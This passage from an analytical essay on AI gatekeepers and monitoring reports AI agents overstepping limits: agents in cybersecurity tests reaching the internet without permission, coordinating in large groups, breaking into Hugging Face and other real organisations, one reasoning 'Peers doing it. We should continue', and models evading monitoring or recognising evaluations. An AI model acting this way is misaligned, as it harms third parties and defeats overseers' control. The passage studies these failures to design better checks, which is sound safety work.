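Even a successful proof would have covered only the network's last layer. It would not have shown that the earlier layers map every harmful text to a point inside the box, and that step is where an unusual text is most likely to cause trouble. The 10,000 toxic examples also served as the definition of harm, so the proof would not have applied to other dangers, such as breaches of privacy. Compared with ARIA's plan, the proof would have covered only a small part of the verifier, with no world model and a specification made only of examples.

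### Monitoring inside AI companies

Developers already use AI monitors on their own agents, but many of these monitors review actions only after the agent has taken them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes both this kind of monitoring and measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes and classifiers. Only the blocking measures are gatekeepers. Later review can reveal patterns across many runs, but it comes too late if an action has already caused irreversible harm.

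Anthropic argued in that report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

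The review is important evidence because METR could see material that outsiders could not. But it was fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The main implication for gatekeepers is that a good safety record so far is weak evidence that the checkers work, because it may only reflect what the agents were unable to do. As agents become more capable, safety will depend more on the same checkers.

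Monitoring may also become harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than earlier models and better at avoiding monitoring. According to AISI's December report on monitoring, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A monitor may therefore catch a different share of bad behaviour in use than in tests.

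Many monitors read the agent's written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Bengio and researchers from several AI companies and institutes argue that this can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Monitors can also read the network's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reported that translating this activity into text was proving practical and that Anthropic already used monitors that relied on such tools, but said they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

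A gatekeeper could use these methods to learn what an agent is trying to do, but not what its action will cause. An agent with good intentions can still switch off the wrong power line. Reading an agent's thoughts is therefore a useful addition to a world model, but cannot replace one.

A warning also helps only if someone understands it. Lu and Bengio describe OpenAI cybersecurity tests in which agents communicated with one another and reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May 2026 but did not recognise the wider risk. The tests continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on 19 July. By then, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gatekeeper with the power to stop the tests could have done so without waiting for people to recognise the risk, but only if it had a rule or forecast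 that classed the agents' behaviour as dangerous.

### When the description of the surroundings is false

Cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models show what can happen when an AI system is wrong about its environment. By September 2026 the company had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. Lu and Bengio discuss three of them, which happened in third-party evaluations. According to their instructions, the agents were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The agents treated the systems of three real organisations as part of the exercise. Anthropic discovered these incidents only when it later reviewed the records.

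The error was in the description of the environment, which is the role a world model plays for a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper with the same description could have made every calculation correctly and still approved the break-ins. Suppose it gives a 0.1% chance that a target is real, and a 90% chance of harm if it is. Then

P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09%,

well below a threshold of 1%.

The gatekeeper could correct itself if it treated the description as a claim that might be wrong. Suppose the agent finds records that are 100 times as likely on a real company's system as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the target is real rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and the risk of harm rises to about 8%, so the gatekeeper refuses the next step. But if the gatekeeper took the description as certain, it would give a real target a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

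The Predictor's training data would record such a description as something the operator said, which should make this kind of correction easier. Ordinary software can also help. A program that tried to reach the internet before the test began could have found the configuration error without judging the agent.

The agents had some of this evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. According to Lu and Bengio, one older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Correcting the older model's world model would therefore not have been enough to stop it. A separate gatekeeper could have stopped it, provided the gatekeeper did not reason in the same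 way.

### Checkers that share the agent's weaknesses

A checker built from the same model as the agent, or a similar one, may accept the same bad reasons for an action. In the OpenAI tests, one agent noted that an attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." A checker that accepted this reasoning would do little to stop such an attack.

That agent was one of many. Lu and Bengio report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

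The agents in this incident were doing tasks rather than judging them, so it does not show that a checker would adopt the same reasoning. But a checker often reads a long record of agents' actions, which may include violations that nobody stopped. Researchers could test whether those violations affect its verdicts by asking it to judge the same action twice, once after a clean record and once after a record full of violations. If the verdicts differed, designers could give the checker only the facts it needs, though it would still need enough history to notice risks that build up over many steps.

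Adding a second checker helps much less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 5% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of them. But if a shared weakness causes four of those five percentage points, together they will still miss about 4%.

Using a different model as the checker does not solve every problem. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and tried forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek models. Using the forecasts as advice again lowered the safety score. Using them as a gate again raised it, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The weaknesses in that experiment therefore did not come only from using the same model as agent and forecaster. Models from different companies may also learn from much of the same text, so choosing a checker from another company is not enough to show that its errors are independent of the agent's.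 Developers would have to measure how often the checker fails on the actions that the agent gets wrong.
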